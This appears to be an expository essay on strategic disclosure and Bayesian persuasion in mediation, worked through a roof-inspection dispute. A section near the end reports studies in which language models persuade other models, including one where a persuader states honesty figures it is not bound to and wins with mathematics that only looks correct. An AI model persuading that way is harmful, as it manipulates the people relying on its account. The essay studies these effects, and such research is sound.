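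Their example is a man accused of robbing a store at 10 p.m. A surveillance video shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. At face value the video favors innocence, because he would have had to race across the city to commit the robbery. But a jury might suspect that only a guilty man would produce such a convenient alibi. An innocent defendant who fears this suspicion might withhold the video, while a guilty one who expects the jury to take it at face value submits it. If the jury believes that innocent defendants are the ones who submit such videos, it will update in the wrong direction, even though everyone has reasoned correctly from their own beliefs about the others, because those beliefs don't match.

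Bull and Watson prove that this can happen when a party's private knowledge is strong compared with the evidence's face-value signal. The jury can even do worse than if it had seen no evidence. The problem disappears when the evidence is strong, because every party who has it gains by submitting it, whatever the jury believes about motives.

Suppose the roof had only two inspections, and the contractor may privately know something three times as likely with a defective roof as with a sound one, such as that it ran out of waterproof membrane. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of a sound roof, so this private knowledge could outweigh it. Two passes together have a ratio of 4, which is enough to outweigh the private knowledge. In such cases, Bull and Watson find that a court guards better against the worst outcome if it admits the two documents only as a bundle, so the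 mediator would accept both passes or neither.

They also consider telling a jury to infer nothing from whether a party disclosed a document. This would be a bad remedy in the roof case, because a mediator who drew no conclusion from the seven missing reports would be back at 0.89, and the contractor could again profit from leaving them out. Compulsory disclosure fits better. They recommend it for relevant documents that are free to produce and whose existence the court can check independently. If the mediator can confirm with the building office that ten inspections took place, demanding all ten reports is safer than guessing why seven are missing.

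Mismatched beliefs could easily arise in an ordinary mediation. A contractor with eight passes might file only the best three, thinking nobody wants to read eight reports with the same result. A sceptical mediator would give the contractor 0.004 instead of 0.97, even though the contractor had lost nothing and had nothing to hide. This may be more common than the flood, since most people who use a mediation service have never heard of unraveling.

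A clear warning would largely solve this problem. Bull and Watson agree that courts can reduce the danger by explaining how they will read common kinds of evidence, but they doubt that a court could do this for every situation, and most jurors have little experience. A platform that uses the same software for thousands of similar disputes has an easier job, at least for standard documents. Before a party files, the platform could display a list of known inspections and state that the mediator will count any inspection without a report as a fail unless the party explains why it is missing. The contractor with eight passes would then file all eight. But the platform can display this list only if someone other than the contractor has kept one.

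## The view that omission survives correct inference

Often only the contractor has kept a list of inspections, so the mediator can't tell whether anything is missing. Even a mediator that makes no mistakes with probabilities and understands exactly what the contractor wants will not learn the whole truth if it is unsure whether the contractor holds further evidence, a condition called uncertain possession. The same is true if the contractor holds more evidence than the contractor has room to show, even when the mediator knows how much more.

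### Hiding among parties that have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose disclosure would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders do not know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so managers disclose only some of what they know.

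To simplify the model, suppose there is one document instead of ten. It is a surveyor's valuation of the contractor's work as a share of the $18,000 price, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (worth the full price), with all values equally likely. The contractor has a valuation with probability p. The mediator knows p, but not whether this contractor has one. A contractor with a valuation can file it or stay silent, while a contractor without one can only stay silent. The mediator proposes $18,000 multiplied by its best estimate of the share.

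Let x be the value at which a contractor gains nothing either way. Contractors with a valuation above x file it, and those below x keep it back. Two groups are then silent:

- Contractors with no valuation make up a share 1 − p of all contractors, and their work is worth 1/2 on average.
- Contractors hiding a valuation make up a share px, and their work is worth x/2 on average.

The mediator's correct estimate for a silent contractor is the average over both groups:

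[(1 − p) × 1/2 + px × x/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

A contractor exactly at the cutoff must get the same from silence as from filing, so this average has to equal x. Multiplying out gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

This formula is the special case of Jung and Kwon's equation in which all values are equally likely. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) states the equation for any distribution of values.

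| Chance that a contractor has a valuation (p) | Cutoff, and estimate after silence (x) | Payment after silence | Silent contractors who are hiding a valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | $7,500 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | $4,300 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | $1,600 | 90% |

Unraveling starts here but soon stops. With p = 0.5, suppose the mediator at first treats silence as ignorance and estimates 0.5. Every contractor with a valuation below 0.5 then withholds it, which lowers the average for silent contractors to 0.417. Those with valuations between 0.417 and 0.5 now do better by filing. Their departure lowers the average again, but only to 0.414, where it settles. Contractors with no valuation have nothing to file, however low the mediator's estimate. Their work is worth 0.5 on average, which keeps the silent group's average high enough that contractors with low valuations still gain by staying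 silent.

A contractor whose valuation came out at 0.10 deserves $1,800 and gets about $7,500. A contractor who never commissioned a valuation has done work worth $9,000 on average and also gets about $7,500. On average, the mediator overpays contractors who withheld a valuation by about $3,700 and underpays those who never had one by about $1,500. Since the second group is larger, the errors cancel exactly, and the estimate is right on average although it is wrong about nearly every silent contractor.

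A mediator would not become more accurate by being more suspicious than the equilibrium requires. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a modern derivation of the model in which informed parties "feign ignorance". They show that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that could be correct for any cutoff the parties might use. Here that estimate is 0.414. If contractors hid only valuations below 0.2, the right estimate after silence would be 0.43, and if they hid everything below 0.6, it would be 0.425. A mediator who went below 0.414 would therefore be too harsh whatever the contractors were doing.

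If a mediator treated silence as proof that the work was worthless, every contractor with a valuation would file it rather than get nothing. The only silent contractors would then be those with no valuation, whose work is worth $9,000 on average, so the mediator couldn't defend zero as an honest estimate. A platform might still choose this policy if it cared more about getting documents than about fairness to parties without them.

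The effect of uncertain possession depends on the kind of document. Most contractors who finish a large job probably have the invoices for materials, so p is close to 1 and silence about them is damning. Possession is less certain for private photographs or a consultant's informal opinion. The effect fades slowly as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, contractors still hide the worst 9% of valuations. Filing a poor document doesn't prove that a party is candid either. At p = 0.9, a contractor with a valuation of only 0.25 files it because silence would leave the contractor slightly worse off.

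### What can draw a hidden document out

Outside information can lead a party to disclose what it had withheld. In Jung and Kwon's analysis, investors may learn bad news from another source, and managers then release a forecast to show that things are less bad than feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. A contractor with a valuation of 0.35 might likewise stay silent until the mediator sees a photograph of a leak, then promptly produce the valuation.

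A penalty for concealment also helps. Kartik and colleagues allow for costs to a party who conceals, such as the risk of a fine if the truth comes out. Their example is Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Under their condition, an expected penalty of $1,800 would lower the cutoff in the valuation example with p = 0.5 from 0.41 to 0.32. Ending concealment altogether would take an expected penalty of $9,000, half the contract price. A platform that caught one concealer in ten would therefore have to set the fine at $90,000, which seems out of proportion to a dispute about a roof.

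Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure can return if parties can publicly spend money on a message that nobody can verify. In the valuation example, a contractor with no valuation would spend $9,000 this way. The mediator would take this as proof that the contractor had none and propose $9,000, the average value. A contractor with a bad valuation would gain nothing by copying this, because the expense would cancel the payment, and the mediator would propose no payment to anyone who stayed silent without spending. Every contractor with a valuation would disclose it, but a contractor without one would end up with nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that parties would settle on this outcome, and their test for choosing between equilibria selects one in which some concealment continues.

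### Why hiding a favorable report can pay

*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out that in Dye's model, a party that discloses any signal shows the reader that it is hiding nothing else. This is true when a party can hold at most one item. It is not true when a party may hold several, because a party that files three reports could still be withholding seven more.

Suppose the form in the inspection example has room for all ten of the contractor's reports, and the mediator thinks the contractor is equally likely to hold three reports or ten. If the contractor files all four of its passes, the mediator can infer that it holds ten reports, so it counts the other six as fails and arrives at 0.02. If the contractor files only three passes, it could be an honest contractor that never had more than three reports.

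Suppose that contractors with ten reports file exactly three passes if they have three, four or five, and file everything if they have more. A mediator who knew this would put the probability of a sound roof at 0.43 after seeing three passes, and would propose about $7,700. A contractor with four passes would therefore raise its payment from $390 to $7,700 by withholding one of them. Filing the fourth pass would help with a naive mediator, but would reveal the contractor's full record to a careful one.

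### The best three of ten

If the form accepts only three reports, the contractor can still omit facts that the mediator cannot infer, even if the mediator knows that the contractor holds ten.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory for this case, building on Milgrom's model of the salesman. A party knows the true state of the world and can show at most K of its N items of evidence about it. The reader knows N and K and tries to estimate that state from what the party shows, while the party wants the estimate to be as high as possible. In equilibrium, the party shows its K best items. The reader understands this and infers that no hidden item is better than the worst one shown.

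With letter grades, the worst item shown can be quite informative. A student who shows their best three grades, an A, a B and a C, has no unseen grade above C. But if the worst report on a roof form is a pass, the mediator can't tell whether the other seven are passes or fails. A sceptical mediator would count them all as fails if the form had room for them. Here the contractor had to leave them out, so the mediator can't infer their content from their absence.

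The mediator should calculate how likely a contractor with ten reports is to have at least three passes. If the roof is sound, the probability is 0.9999. If it is defective, the probability is 0.833, because ten inspections of a defective roof produce fewer than three passes about one time in six. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9999/0.833, or 1.2, compared with 8 when the reports are taken at face value. The posterior probability that the roof is sound is 0.55.

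The mediator may not know N either. If three reports and ten are equally likely, whatever the state of the roof, it has to average over both cases:

- If the roof is sound, the chance of seeing three passes is (0.512 + 0.9999)/2 = 0.756.
- If the roof is defective, the chance is (0.064 + 0.833)/2 = 0.448.

The posterior is 0.756/(0.756 + 0.448) = 0.63. The mediator also learns something about N from the three passes. A contractor with ten reports can fill the form with passes much more easily than one with three, so seeing three passes raises the probability that there were ten reports from 0.50 to 0.76.

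| What the mediator knows | Posterior | Proposed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes, taken at face value | 0.89 | $16,000 |
| Three passes, and N is equally likely to be 3 or 10 | 0.63 | $11,300 |
| Three passes, and N is 10 | 0.55 | $9,800 |
| All ten results | 0.02 | $390 |

Correct inference removes a good part of the contractor's advantage, but both corrected figures remain far above 0.02. The mediator can deduce nothing further. If half of all roofs are sound to begin with, about 55% of the ten-report contractors who fill the form with passes have sound roofs. A lower figure would be unfair to them, and nothing in the submission distinguishes them from this contractor. If the mediator is unsure of N, the honest contractor with only three reports also gets a lower figure, 0.63 instead of 0.89.

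### Imitation and revelation

Farina and colleagues show that adding items to the pool does not always make selected evidence less informative. In their experimental game, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability. Each ball carries a letter from A to D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn are marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender, who wants the receiver to think the urn is red, sees its color, draws N balls and shows up to K of them. Informativeness is the correlation between the true color and the receiver's guess. It is 1 if the receiver always learns the color and 0 if the receiver learns nothing.

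The table gives the theory's predictions for K = 3, along with the chance of having three As to show.

| N | Three As from the red urn | Three As from the yellow urn | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 0.85 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 89% | 0.24 |

Increasing N has two opposing effects. One, which Farina and colleagues call the imitation effect, makes good evidence less convincing because senders with a yellow urn can more easily show what a sender with a red urn would show. After three As, the probability that the urn is red falls from 0.99 at N = 3 to 0.93 at N = 10 and 0.53 at N = 50.

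The other is the revelation effect. As N grows, a receiver learns more from a sender's failure to show good evidence. At N = 3 hardly anyone has three As, so a receiver who doesn't see them learns little, and the probability of a red urn is still 0.48. At N = 10 most senders with a red urn have three As, so not seeing them lowers the probability to 0.10. Between N = 3 and N = 10 this effect is the stronger of the two, so the correlation rises.

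If each kind of item has some chance of turning up in either state, a large enough pool will contain K of the best ones almost every time. Senders in both states then show the same perfect selection, and the reader is left with its prior. If the sender can show only one ball, the correlation is 0.48 at N = 1, 0.45 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50.

The roof case shows the same rise and fall, but at smaller values of N, because a defective roof produces passes much more readily than a yellow urn produces As. With a cap of three reports, the correlation between the state of the roof and the mediator's estimate is 0.62 when N is 3, peaks at 0.67 when N is 4, then drops to 0.30 when N is 10 and 0.04 when N is 20. Selection does the most damage when even a party with a bad case can produce plenty of favorable evidence, such as friendly text messages from a customer who later complained.

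These predictions depend on the party showing its best evidence and the reader expecting it to. The same game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody shows anything because the reader would treat any disclosure as a bad sign. Farina and colleagues prove that the best-K outcome is the only one in which better evidence always gets a better response, and it seems reasonable to expect a mediator to respond that way. They also assume that the reader knows N, but they find that the main predictions hold without this assumption in a simple version with one item shown and two possible results.

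### Length limits and cheap search

A page limit or a cap on exhibits lowers K. Platforms may impose one for good reasons, such as keeping costs down or stopping a wealthy party from overwhelming its opponent with documents. But Farina and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pool of evidence, a higher K never makes the equilibrium less informative. A reader who sees the best five items also sees the best three, and so knows at least as much as a reader who sees only those three.

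The gain can be uneven for a particular dispute. If the mediator knows that there were ten inspections and raises the cap from three reports to four, this contractor files its fourth pass, and the posterior rises from 0.55 to 0.62. It rises because a defective roof is less likely to yield four passes than three. With a fifth slot, the contractor has no pass left and must file a fail or leave a gap. Either way, the mediator can infer that the remaining reports are fails too, and the posterior drops to 0.02.

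The cap's usefulness therefore depends on whether it exceeds the number of good items that a party with a bad case is likely to have. Among contractors with defective roofs and ten reports, 17% cannot fill a three-report form with passes, 38% cannot fill a four-report form, and 63% cannot fill a five-report form. Only 0.6% of contractors with sound roofs would fail to fill the five-report form with passes. In this example, the mediator could learn most of what it needs without asking for all ten reports.

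Farina and colleagues note that a low K may reflect the reader's limited attention, in which case raising K would burden the reader. Limited attention is a weaker reason for a cap when the reader is a language model, which can read ten inspection reports in seconds. It still carries some weight when a human must review the result or the model handles long files badly.

A cap lowers K, while cheap document search raises N, because a party can select only from documents it has found. A contractor who once relied on the few emails they remembered can now have software go through every message, photograph and invoice from the job and rank them by how much they help. If the cap stays at three exhibits, better search should at some point make all parties' submissions look equally good. This is an inference from the theory. The urn game suggests, though, that the first improvements in search could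 help the mediator, since a party that searched thoroughly and still found nothing good probably has a weak case.

A party can also enlarge the pool by creating evidence. The owner of a sound roof needs 3.75 inspections on average to collect three passes, and the owner of a defective one needs 7.5. At $300 per inspection, that is $1,125 against $2,250, a small difference when $18,000 is at stake. Suppose the mediator knows that every contractor keeps commissioning inspections until it has three passes. The passes then carry no information, because everyone gets them, and the posterior stays at 0.50. The contractors gain nothing from the inspections they paid for, but each has a reason to continue because stopping early would make it look worse than the rest.

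Lowering N has less predictable effects than raising K. A procedure could ask for specified documents, say the first three inspections by date, instead of letting the contractor choose. Farina and colleagues warn that reducing a party's discretion in this way can make the reader worse off. In the urn game, cutting the number of balls from 50 to 10 raises the predicted correlation from 0.24 to 0.85, but cutting further to 3 lowers the correlation to 0.70.

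### When selected evidence is better than random evidence

There is a serious argument that selection can help a reader who expects it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares n random observations with the n highest from a larger pool, for a reader who knows the pool's size, and finds that the selected observations are sometimes more informative. One example is whether an examiner should pick the exam questions or let the candidate choose favorites from a longer list.

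This can happen with measurements. Suppose surveyors' estimates of the roof's remaining life follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true figure, with a standard deviation of two years. The contractor commissions ten estimates and submits the highest, which is on average 3.1 years too long. A mediator who knows there were ten can subtract 3.1 years. The corrected figure has a standard deviation of about 1.2 years, compared with two years for a single estimate picked at random.

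Selection helps because very large normal errors are rare. The highest of ten estimates nearly always overshoots, but by a fairly predictable amount that is easy to correct for. The result reverses if errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large overshoots are more common. If individual errors still have a standard deviation of two years, the highest of ten estimates has a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, so the mediator would be better off with a random one. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the boundary between these cases is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a thicker upper tail, under which selection neither helps nor harms.

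They prove that, with normal errors, a single selected observation would reveal the truth completely if the pool were infinitely large. In the urn game, by contrast, a large enough pool destroys all information, because everyone can eventually show the best possible letter. A normal measurement has no maximum, so the best of a thousand estimates for a good roof still tends to exceed the best of a thousand for a bad one. This limit has little practical value, since an earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes the approach to it as extremely slow.

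The argument also gives some support to length limits. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if reading takes a lot of effort and the errors are of the helpful kind, a reader may prefer to commit to a small sample and let the party select it from a large pool at its own expense. The larger pool then partly makes up for the pages the reader doesn't see. But the advantage comes from saving the reader effort. A reader who could read all ten estimates in the roof example without effort could average them, and the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 years, half that of the corrected maximum.

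To correct for selection, the mediator has to know how many estimates there were, which is difficult in most disputes. The 2017 version finds that uncertainty about the extent of selection tends to hurt the reader. If the contractor is equally likely to have commissioned one estimate or ten, the mediator doesn't know whether to subtract nothing or 3.1 years. With no other information about the roof's remaining life, the best it can do is subtract about 1.5 years, which leaves a typical error of 2.2 years, worse than that of a single random estimate. Unlike measurements on an open scale, the contractor's three passes are also capped. A pass is the best result an inspector can give, and ten inspections of a defective roof will usually produce at least three.

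## Steering a rational mediator by choosing what gets investigated

In the roof case so far, the contractor chose which reports to submit after the inspections had taken place. A party can also steer a mediator earlier, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes a party that picks an investigation before anyone knows the result, tells the reader what it picked and reports the outcome in full. The party can still raise its chance of getting the decision it wants, even when the reader reasons correctly.

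In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but must by law report the outcome in full. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

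The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60 flagged defendants, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

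Flagging one more innocent defendant would lower the probability of guilt to 30/61, or about 0.49, and the judge would convict nobody. At 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. Flagging 29 innocent defendants instead of 30 would remove the tie and lose the prosecutor only one of 60 convictions.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about 30 of the 60 she convicts and all 40 she acquits, for the same total of 70.

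### Why posteriors must average to the prior

The judge's posterior is 0.5 for 60% of defendants and 0 for the other 40%, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. This is true of every investigation, because an investigation can sort the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 into different groups but can't change how many there are. If the judge expected a report to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it before reading the report.

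Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is the result of some possible investigation, so the party can choose the posteriors it wants and work backwards to the test. Let v(μ) be the party's payoff when the reader's posterior is μ, and let τₛ be the probability of a result s that leads to the posterior μₛ. The best the party can do from a prior of μ₀ is

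V(μ₀) = max Σ τₛ v(μₛ), subject to Σ τₛ μₛ = μ₀

On a graph of the party's payoff against the posterior, a string stretched tightly over the top traces the concave envelope. The envelope's height at the prior is the best average payoff. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The rising line meets the graph at posteriors of 0 and 0.5, which are the two that the best investigation produces.

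If the graph is already a straight line, the string lies flat against it and the party has nothing to gain. This happens when a mediator proposes $18,000 multiplied by the probability that the roof is sound. The prior is 0.50, so the average proposal is $9,000 whatever the contractor investigates. That protects the mediator only against a contractor who doesn't yet know the answer. One who already holds six failing reports knows that the full record would lower the proposal. The straight line also gives the contractor no reason to investigate, and a contractor who dislikes risk would rather take the certain $9,000 than order a test.

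### Choosing a test for the roof

The choice of test matters when a decision is all or nothing, as many are. Suppose the owner has put the $18,000 in escrow, and the mediator will recommend releasing it only if the probability that the roof is sound is at least 0.8. Nobody has inspected the roof yet, and the contractor has to commission the evidence.

| What the contractor commissions | Sound roofs that pass | Defective roofs that pass | Posterior after a pass | Chance that the mediator recommends release |
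|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0% |
| One ordinary inspection | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Two ordinary inspections, with a pass in both | 64% | 16% | 0.80 | 40% |
| A 24-hour water test | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| A one-hour water test | 100% | 25% | 0.80 | 62.5% |

The one-hour test suits the contractor best because it misses as many defective roofs as the mediator will tolerate. The report on it might say, "The roof passed a one-hour water test." A faithful rewriting keeps that sentence, and the mediator, who knows how often such tests miss a defect, correctly arrives at 0.80. (If the mediator did not know the miss rate and the contractor did, leaving it out would be an ordinary omission.)

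Sceptical inference doesn't help here. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if the party could conceal its results, as long as the reader knew which test it had chosen. If a contractor said nothing after a water test, the reader would infer that the result was a fail. But the reader can't infer the result of the 24-hour test, because nobody ran it.

The contractor can also choose the expert, the period and the metric. It could hire a surveyor known to be lenient on borderline work, measure damp in July instead of February, or report the share of the roof that is watertight instead of the number of rooms that leak.

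Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a party gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with a rational reader. In the escrow example, the mediator's posteriors must average 0.5, so at most 62.5% of them (0.5/0.8) can reach 0.8. A contractor who selected from existing reports could do no better on average against a mediator who inferred correctly.

Neutral rewriting has a limited effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) separates framing, which is wording that shifts the reader's prior whatever the facts are, from the rule that links facts to reports. A neutral rewriter can remove the framing but has to preserve the rule. The paper shows that when the rule is fixed, a tiny change in the prior can suddenly change the sender's payoff. Suppose flattering language kept the mediator's prior at 0.50 and a neutral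 version lowers it to 0.49. A pass in the one-hour test then raises the mediator's belief that the roof is sound to only 0.79, which is too low for release, so the contractor gets nothing. But when the sender can also adjust the rule, the payoff changes smoothly. A contractor who expected the rewriting would order a slightly stricter test, one that misses 24% of defective roofs, and still have a 61% chance of release.

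### Whether a party can really commit

The theory relies on commitment, which *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three parts. The sender chooses a reporting rule before the game starts, honestly tells the receiver what it is, and then follows it.

An ordinary contractor will find the third part difficult to prove. It could run the one-hour test in private and, if the roof failed, run it again. Suppose it allows itself up to three attempts and files only a pass. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of missing the defect, a defective roof gets a pass 58% of the time, and the posterior probability that a roof is sound after a pass is only 0.63. A mediator who suspected this would not recommend release, even for a sound roof that passed the first time. The contractor would therefore benefit from being able to restrict its own options in advance, perhaps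 by inviting the owner to watch the test or by naming the test in the original contract.

Commitment is more plausible for organizations with standing policies. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools with fixed grading rules, firms that decide in advance what information a performance review will use, and medical journals that require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. In disputes, the nearest equivalents are insurers, platforms and employers. An insurer may have a written rule about which engineers examine storm damage and how soon. The engineers' reports are more believable because the insurer made the rule before the storm, applies it to thousands of claims and would find it awkward to make an exception. But the insurer may still have chosen the rule because it tends to produce favorable results.

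A mediator that handles many of an insurer's claims might work out the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies such a receiver, which does not know the sender's rule and estimates it from past signals. The paper assumes that the receiver then acts on this estimate as if it were correct. In practice, a mediator would also need to learn which claims had turned out to be sound, and it may never hear about them after the settlement.

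A sender can sometimes steer the mediator with only partial commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that are sometimes official and sometimes whatever the sender wants, when the reader cannot tell which. Suppose the contractor has a 10% chance of getting the tester to write "pass" regardless of the result. It can compensate by commissioning a stricter test that misses one defective roof in six, which keeps the overall miss rate at 25% and the chance of release at 62.5%. But if the chance of influence exceeds 25%, no test is strict enough for a pass to raise the probability of a sound roof to 0.8, so the mediator never recommends release.

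Kamenica and Gentzkow model a lobbyist trying to influence a politician who can choose any policy on a scale. Depending on how far their interests agree, the lobbyist's best choice is either a fully revealing study or none at all, so the model does not explain why real parties commission slanted studies. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that industries that fund such studies may be aiming at readers who are not fully rational, or may be unable to commit to reporting honestly. The payoffs may also differ from the model's, as in the escrow example, where the decision has a threshold.

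### Language models as senders and receivers

Several studies have put language models into games of this kind, but only some bind the sender to a reporting rule. Lin and colleagues do so through the rules of the game. They gave five models 87 bargaining and persuasion problems, 62 of which had known solutions, and ran each configuration 12 times. On the problems with known solutions, the answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the theory at 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for three chat models. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can work out how to exploit commitment when someone spells out the game, but weaker evidence on whether a model would notice the opportunity in a file of documents.

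Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, ran the games in ordinary language. Their models wrote recommendation letters and argued courtroom cases, and a search procedure improved the instructions given to each side. The results matched the classic theory. The commitment was again real within the game, because the researchers put the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt. A mediator seldom gets such a guarantee. Dütting and colleagues also assumed commitment. They used language models to write advertising slogans and estimate the slogans' effect on beliefs, but used conventional optimization software to find the reporting rule.

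*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the guarantee. Its persuader states in its message how honest it is. A car seller, for example, might say there is an 80% chance they would lie about a bad car, then calculate why the buyer should still accept. In 100 scenarios, averaged over several receiving models, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98% of the time with explicit calculations and 58% with a simple baseline.

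The persuader was not committed to the figures it gave, so a rational receiver had no particular reason to believe them. He and colleagues also tested how much the mathematics mattered, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sides. When the receiver knew about Bayesian persuasion, the persuader succeeded 80% of the time with correct calculations, 75% with irrelevant ones and 56% with incorrect ones. The receiver evidently noticed some errors, but much of the effect may have come from the appearance of mathematical support. A contractor could exploit this by attaching an impressive account of its testing policy.

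*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) includes commitment in its theory but not in its experiment, where the sender can write any message after seeing the true state. Across 475 cases drawn from collections of human arguments, DeepSeek-R1 moved a small Llama model by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with one message, and by 1.27 points over three rounds. These figures measure persuasion in general, so the gain from choosing what gets investigated could be larger or smaller.

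*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment in which language models played only the receiver. Trials from London's Old Bailey were split into pieces of evidence and revealed over three rounds in a fixed order, so no sender chose or committed to anything. After the first round, GPT-5, which was told to follow Bayes' rule, convicted 87.0% of defendants when the evidence most favorable to the prosecution came first and 21.9% when it came last. The model had read different evidence at that point, so the gap isn't necessarily an error, but it shows how far a partial record can move a model even when it is told to reason correctly. Cheng and colleagues also report that the order affected the models' verdicts in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow.

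### What the mediator gains by choosing

If the mediator chose the 24-hour water test, it would get every case right. The contractor's chance of release would drop from 62.5% to 50%, and only contractors with defective roofs would be worse off.

Even an imperfect follow-up test can help the mediator a good deal. A pass in the one-hour test leaves the mediator exactly at its threshold, where even a little extra information is valuable, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note of the judge in their example. Suppose the mediator follows every pass with one ordinary inspection. A pass in that inspection raises the posterior from 0.80 to 0.89, while a fail lowers it to 0.57 and stops the release. If the contractor kept using the one-hour test, its chance of release would drop to 45%.

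A contractor who expected the extra inspection would do best to commission a stricter test, one that misses only one defective roof in twelve. Passing it raises the posterior probability that the roof is sound to 0.92. If the roof then fails the ordinary inspection, the posterior falls to 0.80, which is still enough for release. The contractor's chance of release is 54%, and the mediator releases money for a defective roof in about 4% of all cases, down from 12.5%. If the contractor had kept the one-hour test, the extra inspection would have cut that share to 5%, but one sound roof in five would have failed the inspection, and its contractor would not have received the money. With the stricter test, every contractor with a sound roof gets the money.

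A sender may gain more from proposing first than from knowing more than the receiver. When Lin and colleagues let the same player propose the reporting rule every time, o3 in that role took 0.66 of a possible 0.67. When the players took turns, the final proposer took 0.49 on average. They conclude that most of the sender's leverage comes from proposing first.

A mediator could take that advantage by announcing in advance that it will recommend release only after a pass in the 24-hour test. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a reader who can commit to the party's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains can force a fully informative investigation. Keeping to the announcement is difficult because a mediator deciding only this case would be willing to release the money after a pass in the one-hour test, with a posterior of 0.80. A platform with a published rule for thousands of cases has more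 reason to refuse, but it also has to know which tests are available and whether a contractor can afford them.

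## The view that the opposing party will supply what is missing

So far the owner has had nothing to file, and the mediator has had to work out alone what the contractor left out. But most disputes have two active sides. The contractor and the owner are fighting over the same $18,000, so the owner gains from submitting a report that hurts the contractor. On this view, the mediator doesn't need to suspect anyone, because each party will correct the other's omissions. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, note that the same belief has motivated adversarial courts and the protection of a free press.

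Milgrom and Roberts showed that a sceptical reader may need only one informed party. They also found that competition between parties doesn't generally help a reader who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the reader's need to know what evidence exists and to reason about motives. This would help a mediator that does not know how many inspections there were.

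The argument applies when both parties hold the full record and the mediator takes whatever it reads at face value. If the mediator proposes more than the full record supports, the owner gains by filing the rest, and if it proposes less, the contractor does. The only proposal that neither party can improve by completing the record is therefore the one a fully informed mediator would make.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result, some party must want the truth known, whatever it is. That party must also be able to prove it. Vaccari (2023) gives the conditions as well-informed parties and a prohibitive cost of misreporting.

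Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also work when the decision maker tries to advance the parties' welfare, which is closer to what many mediators do. If a settlement gives the parties the largest possible total benefit, any other settlement leaves at least one of them worse off. That party has a reason to reveal the facts that support the better settlement.

### An owner with copies of the reports

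Suppose the inspectors sent all ten reports to the owner as well. The contractor files three passes, and the owner answers with the six fails. A mediator that multiplies the likelihood ratios gets odds of 8/729, a posterior of about 0.01 and a payment of $195. The contractor now has a reason to file the fourth pass, which doubles the odds and brings the payment to about $390. The mediator then reaches the same result as it would with the full record, without knowing N or inferring anything from what a party left out.

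The honest contractor, who had only three inspections and passed them all, also does well. The owner has no failing report to file, so the posterior stays at 0.89 and the payment at $16,000. An informed owner easily separates these two contractors, which the mediator could not do through sceptical inference when it was unsure how many reports they held.

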